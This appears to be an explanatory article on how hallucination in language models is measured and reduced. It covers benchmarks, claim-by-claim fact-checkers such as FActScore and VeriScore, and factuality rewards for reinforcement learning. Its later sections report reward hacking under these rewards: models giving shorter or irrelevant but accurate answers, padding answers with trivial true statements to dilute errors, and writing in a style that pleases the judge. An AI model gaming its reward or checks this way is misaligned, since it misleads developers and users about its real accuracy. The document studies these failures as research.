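A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it answers few questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model must therefore have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it did not get right, or roughly 57%. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate could easily think that most of the model's answers were false.

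Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by commercial standards, is third at 8%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that a model with about 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, on the previous version of the test. A model that knows very little can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

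The rate can also rise while a model learns more. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the previous version:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |

The newer model attempted more questions and gained about as many right answers as wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. It scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but it answered more often when uncertain and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

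Models have clearly improved over a longer period. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A year later the best is 67, on a version from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The gain did not come from memorising the published questions. Across 86 models, the average net score on public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on private ones.

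### Invented references and unsupported claims

A model that can search the web needs to remember fewer facts, but it can still misreport what it finds. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test this in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. It has 950 opening questions, and a second language model generates two follow-ups to each. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

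Except in coding, a judge program then looks up the source, reads the full text where possible, and checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. On about 120 claims from answers about research, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. In coding, a whole reply counts as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, import or function.

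The strongest models in the February 2026 paper were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Web search lowered Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's, with reasoning on, from 53.8% to 38.2%. But search slightly raised Opus 4.5's rate in coding, from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's in law, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

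| Model | Incorrect reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed roughly four-fifths of the incorrect references, but about two-thirds of Opus's unsupported content and less than a third of GPT-5.2's. This may be because references are easier to check than content. Searching for a title quickly shows whether a paper exists, while checking its content requires finding and reading the right passage. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

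But incorrect references were less common than unsupported content even when the models couldn't use search to check anything. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a paper's title appears on many web pages, whereas its details usually appear only in the paper itself.

The coding results help compare the two explanations. A program can detect a nonexistent package, import or function about equally easily, so if only ease of checking mattered, training with test cases should have reduced all three errors to a similar degree. But invented function calls were still the most common, which fits the explanation based on how often the information appears online. Code also usually contains more function calls than imports, which gives more chances for error. Checkability probably helps explain why some errors disappear sooner than others, but it isn't the only cause.

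Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the tasks with citations but fell in coding, apparently because the follow-up coding questions became narrower.

In a separate test with short questions, the models declined to answer more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects appear in the training text just enough to prompt a guess. A developer who tests a model only with made-up names could therefore overestimate how often it declines to guess about real subjects.

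### Why falling error rates do not show which method worked

A new model usually differs from the last one in size, training data, rewards and tools. HalluHard separates some of these differences within OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The rates are averages over the four subjects.

| Change | Hallucination rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (GPT-5-nano to GPT-5) | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| Newer version (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) | 71.8% | 58.8% |
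| Reasoning switched on (GPT-5.2) | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| Web search added (GPT-5.2 with reasoning) | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Size, reasoning and search each lowered the rate without requiring a new reward for accuracy. Such a reward may have contributed to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but so may newer data or other changes between the versions.

The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's latest results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the October 2026 model as a significant step up on factuality. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured an error rate of 16.7% on an internal test at low reasoning effort, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The older model's rate is so high that the test presumably consists of difficult questions, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often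 the models err in everyday use. A single error rate also doesn't show whether the new model knows more or declines to answer more often.

The style of an answer can also affect how many errors it contains. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced an update that would make the model more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. If a more focused answer makes ten claims instead of twenty, it will contain half as many errors on average, even if each claim is just as likely to be wrong.

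Research papers disclose much more about training for accuracy. Both Chen and colleagues and Li and Ng describe their rewards in full and compare versions with and without particular parts. But they trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a commercial developer may use different methods or get different results with larger models. To show that a reward for accuracy had worked in a commercial model, a developer would have to train two versions that differed only in that reward, then publish how many questions each answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

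## How is a long answer checked fact by fact?

Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals works when each question has one short answer. But a biography makes dozens of statements, and some can be right while others are wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied biographies by three chatbots and counted an average of 26 to 41 facts per biography. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Researchers therefore split a long answer into atomic claims, short statements that a checker can judge one by one.

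### One biography, step by step

Most automatic checkers follow roughly the same steps. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, discard claims that no evidence could settle, search for evidence on the rest, judge each remaining claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. Language models perform most of these steps, and the evidence comes from a search engine or a collection of documents.

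Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist:

> Elsa Varga was a Hungarian chemist born in 1921. She invented a rust-proof paint at the Danube Shipyard. It won a state prize in 1956. She kept bees for forty years. No teacher of her generation was more inspiring.

Suppose also that every factual statement here is true. An encyclopedia confirms most of them, but an obituary wrongly gives her birth year as 1923, and nobody ever wrote about her bees. A checker might handle the answer like this:

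| Claim after splitting | What happens to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varga was Hungarian | The encyclopedia confirms it | Supported |
| Varga was a chemist | The encyclopedia confirms it | Supported |
| Varga was born in 1921 | The encyclopedia and the obituary disagree | Unsupported |
| She invented a rust-proof paint | "She" becomes "Varga", and the encyclopedia confirms it | Supported |
| She invented it at the Danube Shipyard | The same | Supported |
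| It won a state prize in 1956 | The checker takes "it" to mean the shipyard, and finds no such prize | Unsupported |
| She kept bees for forty years | The search finds nothing | Unsupported |
| No teacher of her generation was more inspiring | The checker discards it as an opinion | Not counted |

Splitting can also go wrong. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how an earlier checker split a sentence praising Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so the sentence counted four times. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. If a sentence says that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation, a checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that the victory contributed to the reputation.

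In the judging step, VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built, is meant to treat a claim as unsupported if some search results back it and others contradict it. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice, conflicting results can make the verdict flip.

The usual score for the answer is its factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims checked

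Varga's biography scores 4/7, or 57%. It would have scored 5/7, or 71%, if the checker had resolved the pronoun "it" correctly, and 4/8, or 50%, if the checker had kept the opinion and marked it unsupported. The biography contains no factual errors, so every lost point was due to the checker or the evidence.

### Why nobody agrees on how to measure recall

A model could get a perfect score by writing only "Elsa Varga was Hungarian". To penalise this, a checker would also need to measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Min and colleagues give an example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it. A reader can notice the omission, but a program would need a list of everything the biography should contain, and no such list exists for most questions.

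One way around this is to set a target number of facts, K, and combine precision with progress towards the target:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a K of 8, the four supported claims about Varga give a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.53. With a K of 20, the same answer gets an F1 of 0.30. The choice of K also affects real models' scores. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on one set of questions with a K of 64, and 66.4 with a K of 178.

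Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer among all the models in the comparison. Adding a model that makes many claims per answer can therefore change the other models' scores, and a short answer that fully meets the request can lose points. Later papers count claims differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Rajendhran and colleagues' recall formula counts every verifiable claim in the answer, supported or not, so a false claim can raise recall.

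The alternative is to build a list of reference facts and measure how many of them the answer covers, which is how *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) extracted such lists from documents that a search found for each question. A language model then rated each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic, so that leaving out a birthplace could lower the score more than leaving out a hobby. When all facts counted equally, GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% of them on one set of questions and only 7.2% on another. This measure is closer to what recall should mean, but its denominator depends on which documents the search returned and on a model's ratings of the facts.

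### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

To compute the first FActScores, Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators about $4 per biography to check every claim against English Wikipedia. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. A model's score was the average over the biographies it wrote, so declining to write one did not lower its score.

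The method was tested on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because it assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for a footballer's career statistics, but much less so for an essay on the causes of a war.

Min and colleagues automated the checking with a language model that was given passages from Wikipedia. For each chatbot, at least one version of the checker came within two percentage points of the human score, but this did not make it reliable on single claims. ChatGPT classified individual claims more accurately than a smaller LLaMA model combined with a statistical check, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The smaller model's mistakes went both ways and largely cancelled out, so its averages were often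 closer to the human ones. An average over hundreds of biographies can hide errors that matter a great deal if a developer uses the score to reward single answers.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check claims on almost any subject. It also added a step that rewrites vague references such as "it", a step that removes claims irrelevant to the question, and the F1@K score. Song and colleagues found that the relevance step also removed claims worth checking. SAFE still tried to verify every remaining claim, including statements like "My grandpa assembled a TV", and took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4.

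VeriScore, also from 2024, looks only for verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state of affairs that a reliable source could confirm. It skips most advice, fiction and opinions, but occasionally extracts a claim that no source could settle. It found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories. The program reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with the right nouns during extraction instead of in a separate step. When annotators compared the two programs' lists of claims, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. But VeriScore doesn't check whether claims are relevant, so a true statement about the wrong subject counts in the answer's favour.

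### Supported, or merely not contradicted?

Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, nearly always because they did not address some part of the claim.

One example is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. VeriScore therefore marks the claim as unsupported, just as it would a claim that the evidence refuted. A checker that looks only for contradictions would not flag it.

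The choice between these two rules affects a large share of claims. Jafari and colleagues sorted the claims of six models into supported, contradicted and neither, and "neither" was the largest group for every model on every set of questions. Contradictions were most common in biographies, probably because a wrong birth year conflicts directly with the right one. Even there, low factual precision mostly means that the checker could not confirm the claims, not that it found them to be false.

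How much a source's silence should count against a claim depends on whether the source would probably have mentioned the fact if it were true. When Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by Perplexity that annotators had rejected, Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were claims that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true. For example, one was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. A missing film credit is decent evidence that the claim is false, while a missing reference to somebody's beehives is hardly evidence at all. Requiring support ignores this difference and penalizes true but obscure statements. Looking only for contradictions ignores it too, and accepts any invention too obscure for a source to contradict.

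### Reading the whole answer once

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the second rule without splitting the answer. Its checker, a 32-billion-parameter language model, reads the question, the complete answer and up to eight retrieved passages together. It scores the answer 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

This avoids several of the problems with Varga's biography. The checker sees the sentence before "It won a state prize", so it is more likely to recognize that "It" means the paint. It doesn't have to decide whether a remark about teaching counts as a claim, and the statement about bees passes because no source contradicts it. But the obituary's wrong birth year would still make the whole answer fail, with a score of 0 instead of 57%.

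An all-or-nothing score is also a poor measure of how bad an answer is, because an answer with one wrong date gets the same score as one with a fabricated career. It puts long answers at a disadvantage too. If each of 25 claims has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer has only a 60% chance of being free of errors. A claim-by-claim checker would usually give such an answer a precision of 96% or more.

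The verdict also depends on having passages that could reveal an error. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages per question in advance by searching with a reference answer. If a model makes up something the reference answer doesn't mention, those pages may well not cover it, and the false claim passes the check. The researchers acknowledge that the pages may miss some information, but they expect them to have a high chance of exposing an incorrect answer.

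A model can identify and judge all the claims in an answer in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this, given the answer and its search results. Its scores for individual answers correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's. GPT-4o, given only a few examples of the task, reached 0.33, so the task seems to need special training. The trained model still gave 18% of VeriScore's claims a different verdict and missed another 15%.

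### How often are the checkers right?

The natural way to test a checker is to compare its verdicts with people's, but people also disagree with each other. How much they disagree varies greatly with the evidence.

People agree most when they only need to decide whether a short text supports a fact. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), two annotators did this for 200 pairs of texts and facts and agreed on 92%. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators checking claims made by AI search systems agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

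Web search results are harder to interpret. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims from biographies and other long answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and agreed with each other on 78%. For scientific subjects, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) used two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, to label 958 claims in total. They agreed on whether a claim was worth checking in 77% of cases, and on whether the evidence supported it in 72%.

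| Study | Evidence | Agreement between two people | Agreement of a checker with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Sources for AI search answers | 88% | 80–90%, three models against one annotator |
| Amatya and colleagues | Web search results | 78% | 84%, VeriScore against claims on which both people agreed |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | A survey paper and web search results | 72% | 69%, VeriScore |

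VeriScore's verdicts matched one annotator's on 80% of claims and the other's on 75%, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. Its 84% figure excludes the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hardest, so it doesn't show that VeriScore is better than a person.

Raw percentages also overstate agreement when most claims deserve the same verdict, because two people who always answered "supported" would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between people, kappa was 0.84 for the short texts, 0.50 for Amatya and colleagues' web results and 0.30 for the scientific claims. In the arts and humanities it was 0.06, barely above chance. On the scientific claims, kappa between VeriScore and people was 0.27, compared with 0.05 for *OpenFActScore* (2025),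 an open-source version of FActScore. VeriScore had an advantage, however, because the annotators mainly used its search results.

VeriScore is less reliable when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Where Amatya and colleagues' annotators agreed, 97% of the claims it accepted were supported, but only 65% of the claims it rejected were unsupported. Suppose those rates held for an answer with 100 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 40. About 39 of the accepted claims would be supported, but so would about 21 of the 60 rejected claims. The answer's measured precision would be 40%, while its actual precision would be about 60%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed.

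More capable judges can disagree with people for a different reason. In the study of AI search, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model's stricter standard for claims that overstated their source. Compared with a second annotator on a different set of claims, the model missed only one unsupported claim out of 46. Careful readers can disagree about whether "helped to develop" supports "developed", and a better model will not settle that disagreement.

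The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. Amatya and colleagues used the same judge to check an untrained Llama model's biographies twice. Precision was 35% with web search and 14% with only the subject's Wikipedia article, because the article supported just two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. Even with everything held constant, two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little unless both scores come from the same checker, evidence and K.

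### What a check costs

On average, VeriScore finds 23 claims in an answer of 14 sentences. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, it calls a language model once per sentence to extract the claims, runs one search per claim, and calls a model once more per claim for the verdict. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds, including about 21 for the searches. Commercial models are also expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, which is not much less than the $4 that Min and colleagues had paid people. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to do the work.

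That was still too slow for reinforcement learning, where the model can't learn from an answer until it has been scored. Chen and colleagues at Meta found that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and they got their own version below five seconds. Their version sends all the sentences to the extraction model together, runs the searches at the same time, and then judges all the claims together. The amount of work stays about the same, but it is split across a group of machines, each running a model with 70 billion parameters.

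The other approaches make checking faster. Rajendhran and colleagues' single-pass model is 6.6 times faster than the original VeriScore, and it searches once per sentence instead of once per claim. On the same hardware, Chen, Asai and colleagues' search for contradictions checks two to four times as many answers in a given time as claim-by-claim checking does.

Checking four answers to each of 4,000 questions, one after another, would take 22 days at two minutes per answer, or 22 hours at five seconds per answer.

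## What happens when the fact-checker becomes the reward?

A fact-checker that takes five seconds per answer is fast enough to run during reinforcement learning, so a developer can use its score as the reward. The model then learns to do whatever raises the score, which includes making fewer false statements but also saying less, moving to a subject it knows better, or padding the answer with facts too obvious to get wrong. The last three are reward hacking, and factual rewards differ mainly in which of these shortcuts still raise the score.

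### Training on ranked pairs of answers

Early work ran the checker before training instead of during it. In 2023, Tian and colleagues scored a model's own answers with FActScore and arranged them in pairs, each with a more accurate and a less accurate answer, according to Amatya and colleagues. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only such pairs and no reward during training. For each pair, DPO lowers

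loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

Here P is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer more strongly than the starting model did.

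In FLAME (2024), Lin and colleagues sorted the training prompts by whether they asked for facts. The model first learned to imitate example answers. For factual prompts, these were its own answers instead of text by people, because imitating facts that a model doesn't know can teach it to make things up. In the next stage, the researchers ranked answers to factual prompts by factual precision and answers to other prompts by how well they followed the instruction.

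Training of this kind tends to shorten answers. Deleting false statements makes an answer both more precise and shorter, so the better answer in a pair is usually the shorter one, and DPO can lower its loss by favouring short answers in general. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues at Meta paired only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way stayed detailed, with supported claims per answer rising from 23.5 to 25.7 while precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%. But controlling for length was evidently not enough to keep the answers useful, since GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

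The pairs also go out of date. They contain mistakes the model made before training, and it makes different ones as it changes.

### The Meta reward, term by term

Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores answers that the current model has just written. Chen and colleagues at Meta used a version of GRPO with this reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An output that fails to separate its reasoning from its answer gets a reward of −1. The checker reads only the answer, so the model can consider a false statement in its reasoning without losing points.

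The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It discourages false statements, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also favours longer answers of equal precision. An answer with one true claim and no false ones earns 0.5, one with ten earns 0.91, and one with fifty earns 0.98.

The second term discourages short answers more directly by rewarding each supported claim. Because the reward is logarithmic, each additional claim adds less than the one before, so going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds over six times as much reward as going from 50 to 55.

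Neither of these terms depends on the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. A model could go further and recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. The third term is meant to reduce the reward for such answers, since a judge that has read the question should prefer an ordinary answer.

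Some invented answers to the Wildes question show how the terms add up with a λ of 0.01 and a μ of 0.1, two of the values that the researchers tried:

| Answer | Supported / all claims | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact about Wildes | 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| A biography with some errors, better than the reference | 15 / 20 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
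| One fact about Wildes and 29 about immigration law | 30 / 30 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.00 |

The reward ranks the biography above the single fact, but the lecture on immigration law still scores highest. At this weight, beating the reference adds only as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. The third term can therefore decide between answers of similar accuracy, but an irrelevant answer can still score higher if the model is far more accurate on the irrelevant subject.

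### What each term did in training

Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model on 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each, and tested it on six sets of questions. They repeated the training with different weights. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
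|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

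The paper's main results are a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower and answers with 23% more supported claims. Both come from the version trained with a λ of 0, without the explicit reward for detail. Part of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate the most accurate of its own reasoned answers. This stage alone raised precision by 10.9 points, but it also cut the number of supported claims to 17.5, which reinforcement learning then raised to 29.0.

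Rewarding precision alone didn't lead to much shorter answers in this table, although Chen and colleagues warn that it does. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because of the 1 in the denominator. Irrelevance was the bigger problem. The judge preferred the original model more often than not, and did so even more often when the reward for detail was added. Adding that reward also raised precision, because the model added general statements that were easy to get right but less relevant to the question.

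The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With a larger weight on detail, the model stated 88% more supported facts than the original, but the win rate fell below 50% again. A developer who measured only precision and detail would have chosen either the version with the highest precision or the one with the most supported facts, and the judge preferred the original model to both.

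The best version's precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, but more than half of its claims still lacked support. The tests also used VeriScore, the checker on which Chen and colleagues had based the reward, though with different models inside it. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from habits that raise the score without making answers more accurate.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

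Researchers at the University of Washington and other institutions used a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if their whole-answer check finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer with true statements therefore can't make up for a detected error.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The long answers they tested were biographies and responses to WildHallucination, which asks about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. For these, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that a checker could not support. For the short questions of PopQA and GPQA, it is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. On general requests, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, with a correction for length.

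| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Average, long answers | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
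| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of 76.2% for the untrained model's long answers on biographies alone. Its results section gives 61.9%, the average of biographies and WildHallucination. The reduction of about 39% in the abstract refers to that average, which fell to 37.5%.

On long answers, the binary reward beat the VeriScore reward by only 3.1 points, and on WildHallucination the two scored almost the same. The differences were larger on short questions and on AlpacaEval. With a smaller version of the model, which has 4 billion parameters, the binary reward had a clearer advantage on long answers (37.7% against 46.9%).

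The quality judge made long answers less accurate. When the researchers corrected a factual error in a response, its score rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Such a judge can discourage irrelevant answers, but the Meta reward needs its other terms to discourage false ones.

General ability did not decline under the binary reward. The average score across ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming rose from 61.6 to 62.2, whereas it fell to 59.6 after VeriScore training. Most of the VeriScore model's loss came from AlpacaEval and a similar test, ArenaHard, both of which use a judge. Mathematics and programming scores hardly changed under either reward.

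Two details of the experiment make this comparison less conclusive. The VeriScore reward did not include Meta's relevance term. In Meta's own tests, a judge preferred the original model to one trained without this term, so the drop on AlpacaEval confirms that finding but isn't evidence against the full Meta reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training early if a general ability fell by more than 10%. They stopped training with the VeriScore reward after 1,000 steps, about half as many as for the others. The results therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the choice of reward.

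### Why the model didn't decline everything

The binary reward gives "I don't know" a full point because it contradicts nothing. On short questions, a correct answer also earns 1 and an error earns 0, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and it has a lower one unless the model is certain to be right.

The trained model abstained much less often than this incentive suggests, on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. On PopQA, its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, while its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the prompt required an answer, the model did as well as before training, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

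Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to the drift penalty, the KL term that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Correct answers already earn the full reward, so replacing them with abstentions would increase the penalty without raising the reward. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the reward by one point. However, the model must already say "I don't know" sometimes, which Qwen3 had learned to do in its earlier training.

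### Does an all-or-nothing reward favour short answers?

Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is then free of errors with probability 0.95ⁿ:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of no errors | Chance that all eight samples contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | practically 0% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |

This reward should therefore push the model toward short answers. The last column shows a further problem for GRPO, which in this experiment sampled eight answers per prompt. If all eight get 0, the training signal is zero. For 50-claim answers this would happen about half the time, and more often with a less accurate model. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts against sources, reports the same failure when an output must get several parts right at once to earn its reward.

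The biographies in the experiment had far more errors than this example. Before training, the model made an average of 30.0 claims per biography, of which 8.8 were correct. The reward required only that the retrieved passages not contradict any claim, so many unsupported claims got through and rewards still varied somewhat among the eight samples. If it had required evidence for every claim, almost no biography would have earned a point.

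Training shortened the biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, at 8.6. Cutting claims at random would have left about four correct ones, so the model had learned to leave out the claims most likely to be wrong. Its answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and the judge preferred them about as often as before, even without a correction for length (59.3% against 59.4%).

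The drift penalty helps explain why the model didn't shrink its answers to a single safe sentence. As with RLVR in general, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β). With a β of 0.001, the setting for the 8-billion-parameter model, earning the point multiplies an answer's probability by e^1000 relative to an answer that doesn't earn it. The best possible policy would therefore write almost only answers without detected errors, but it would keep the relative probabilities those answers had in the starting model.

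Suppose the starting model writes 20-claim answers half the time and 50-claim answers the other half. If the checker catches every error, the ideal policy writes 20-claim answers about 82% of the time, since 36 / (36 + 8) is about 0.82. The shift towards brevity is real but limited. A one-claim answer is less than three times as likely to be free of errors as a 20-claim answer, so if the starting model almost never writes one-claim answers, the ideal policy almost never does either.

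Actual training can overshoot this ideal. In one comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a β of 0.001 the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contained errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The difference doesn't follow from the formula, because e^333 is also so large that the two ideal policies are practically the same. The penalty probably matters during training, when it counteracts each update's pull towards short answers. Their version of GRPO may strengthen that pull because it averages each answer's update over its tokens, so every token of a short successful answer gets a larger push. They still used a β of 0.001 to train the main 8-billion-parameter model, so the safe setting seems to depend on the model.

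The researchers also tested which features of the reward mattered:

- **A cut-off.** An answer earned 1 if VeriScore supported at least half of its claims, and 0 otherwise. The score was still sensitive to writing style, and the model became less useful.
- **A share of uncontradicted claims.** The model raised its score with true statements that were less relevant to the question.
- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The model learned to write in a style that the rating model favoured.

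None of these did as well as a single verdict on the whole answer, so neither binary scoring nor checking only for contradictions was enough by itself. The binary reward still has no term for relevance. A safe lecture on immigration law would earn the same point as an accurate biography of Leon Wildes, and only the drift penalty discourages the model from giving the lecture instead.

### Diluting errors with trivial facts

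When a reward depends on the share of false claims, a model can improve its score without correcting any of them. Suppose a medical answer contains ten claims and two are false, an error rate of 20%. If the model adds ten obviously true statements, such as "sleep is good for your health", the rate falls to 10% even though both errors remain.

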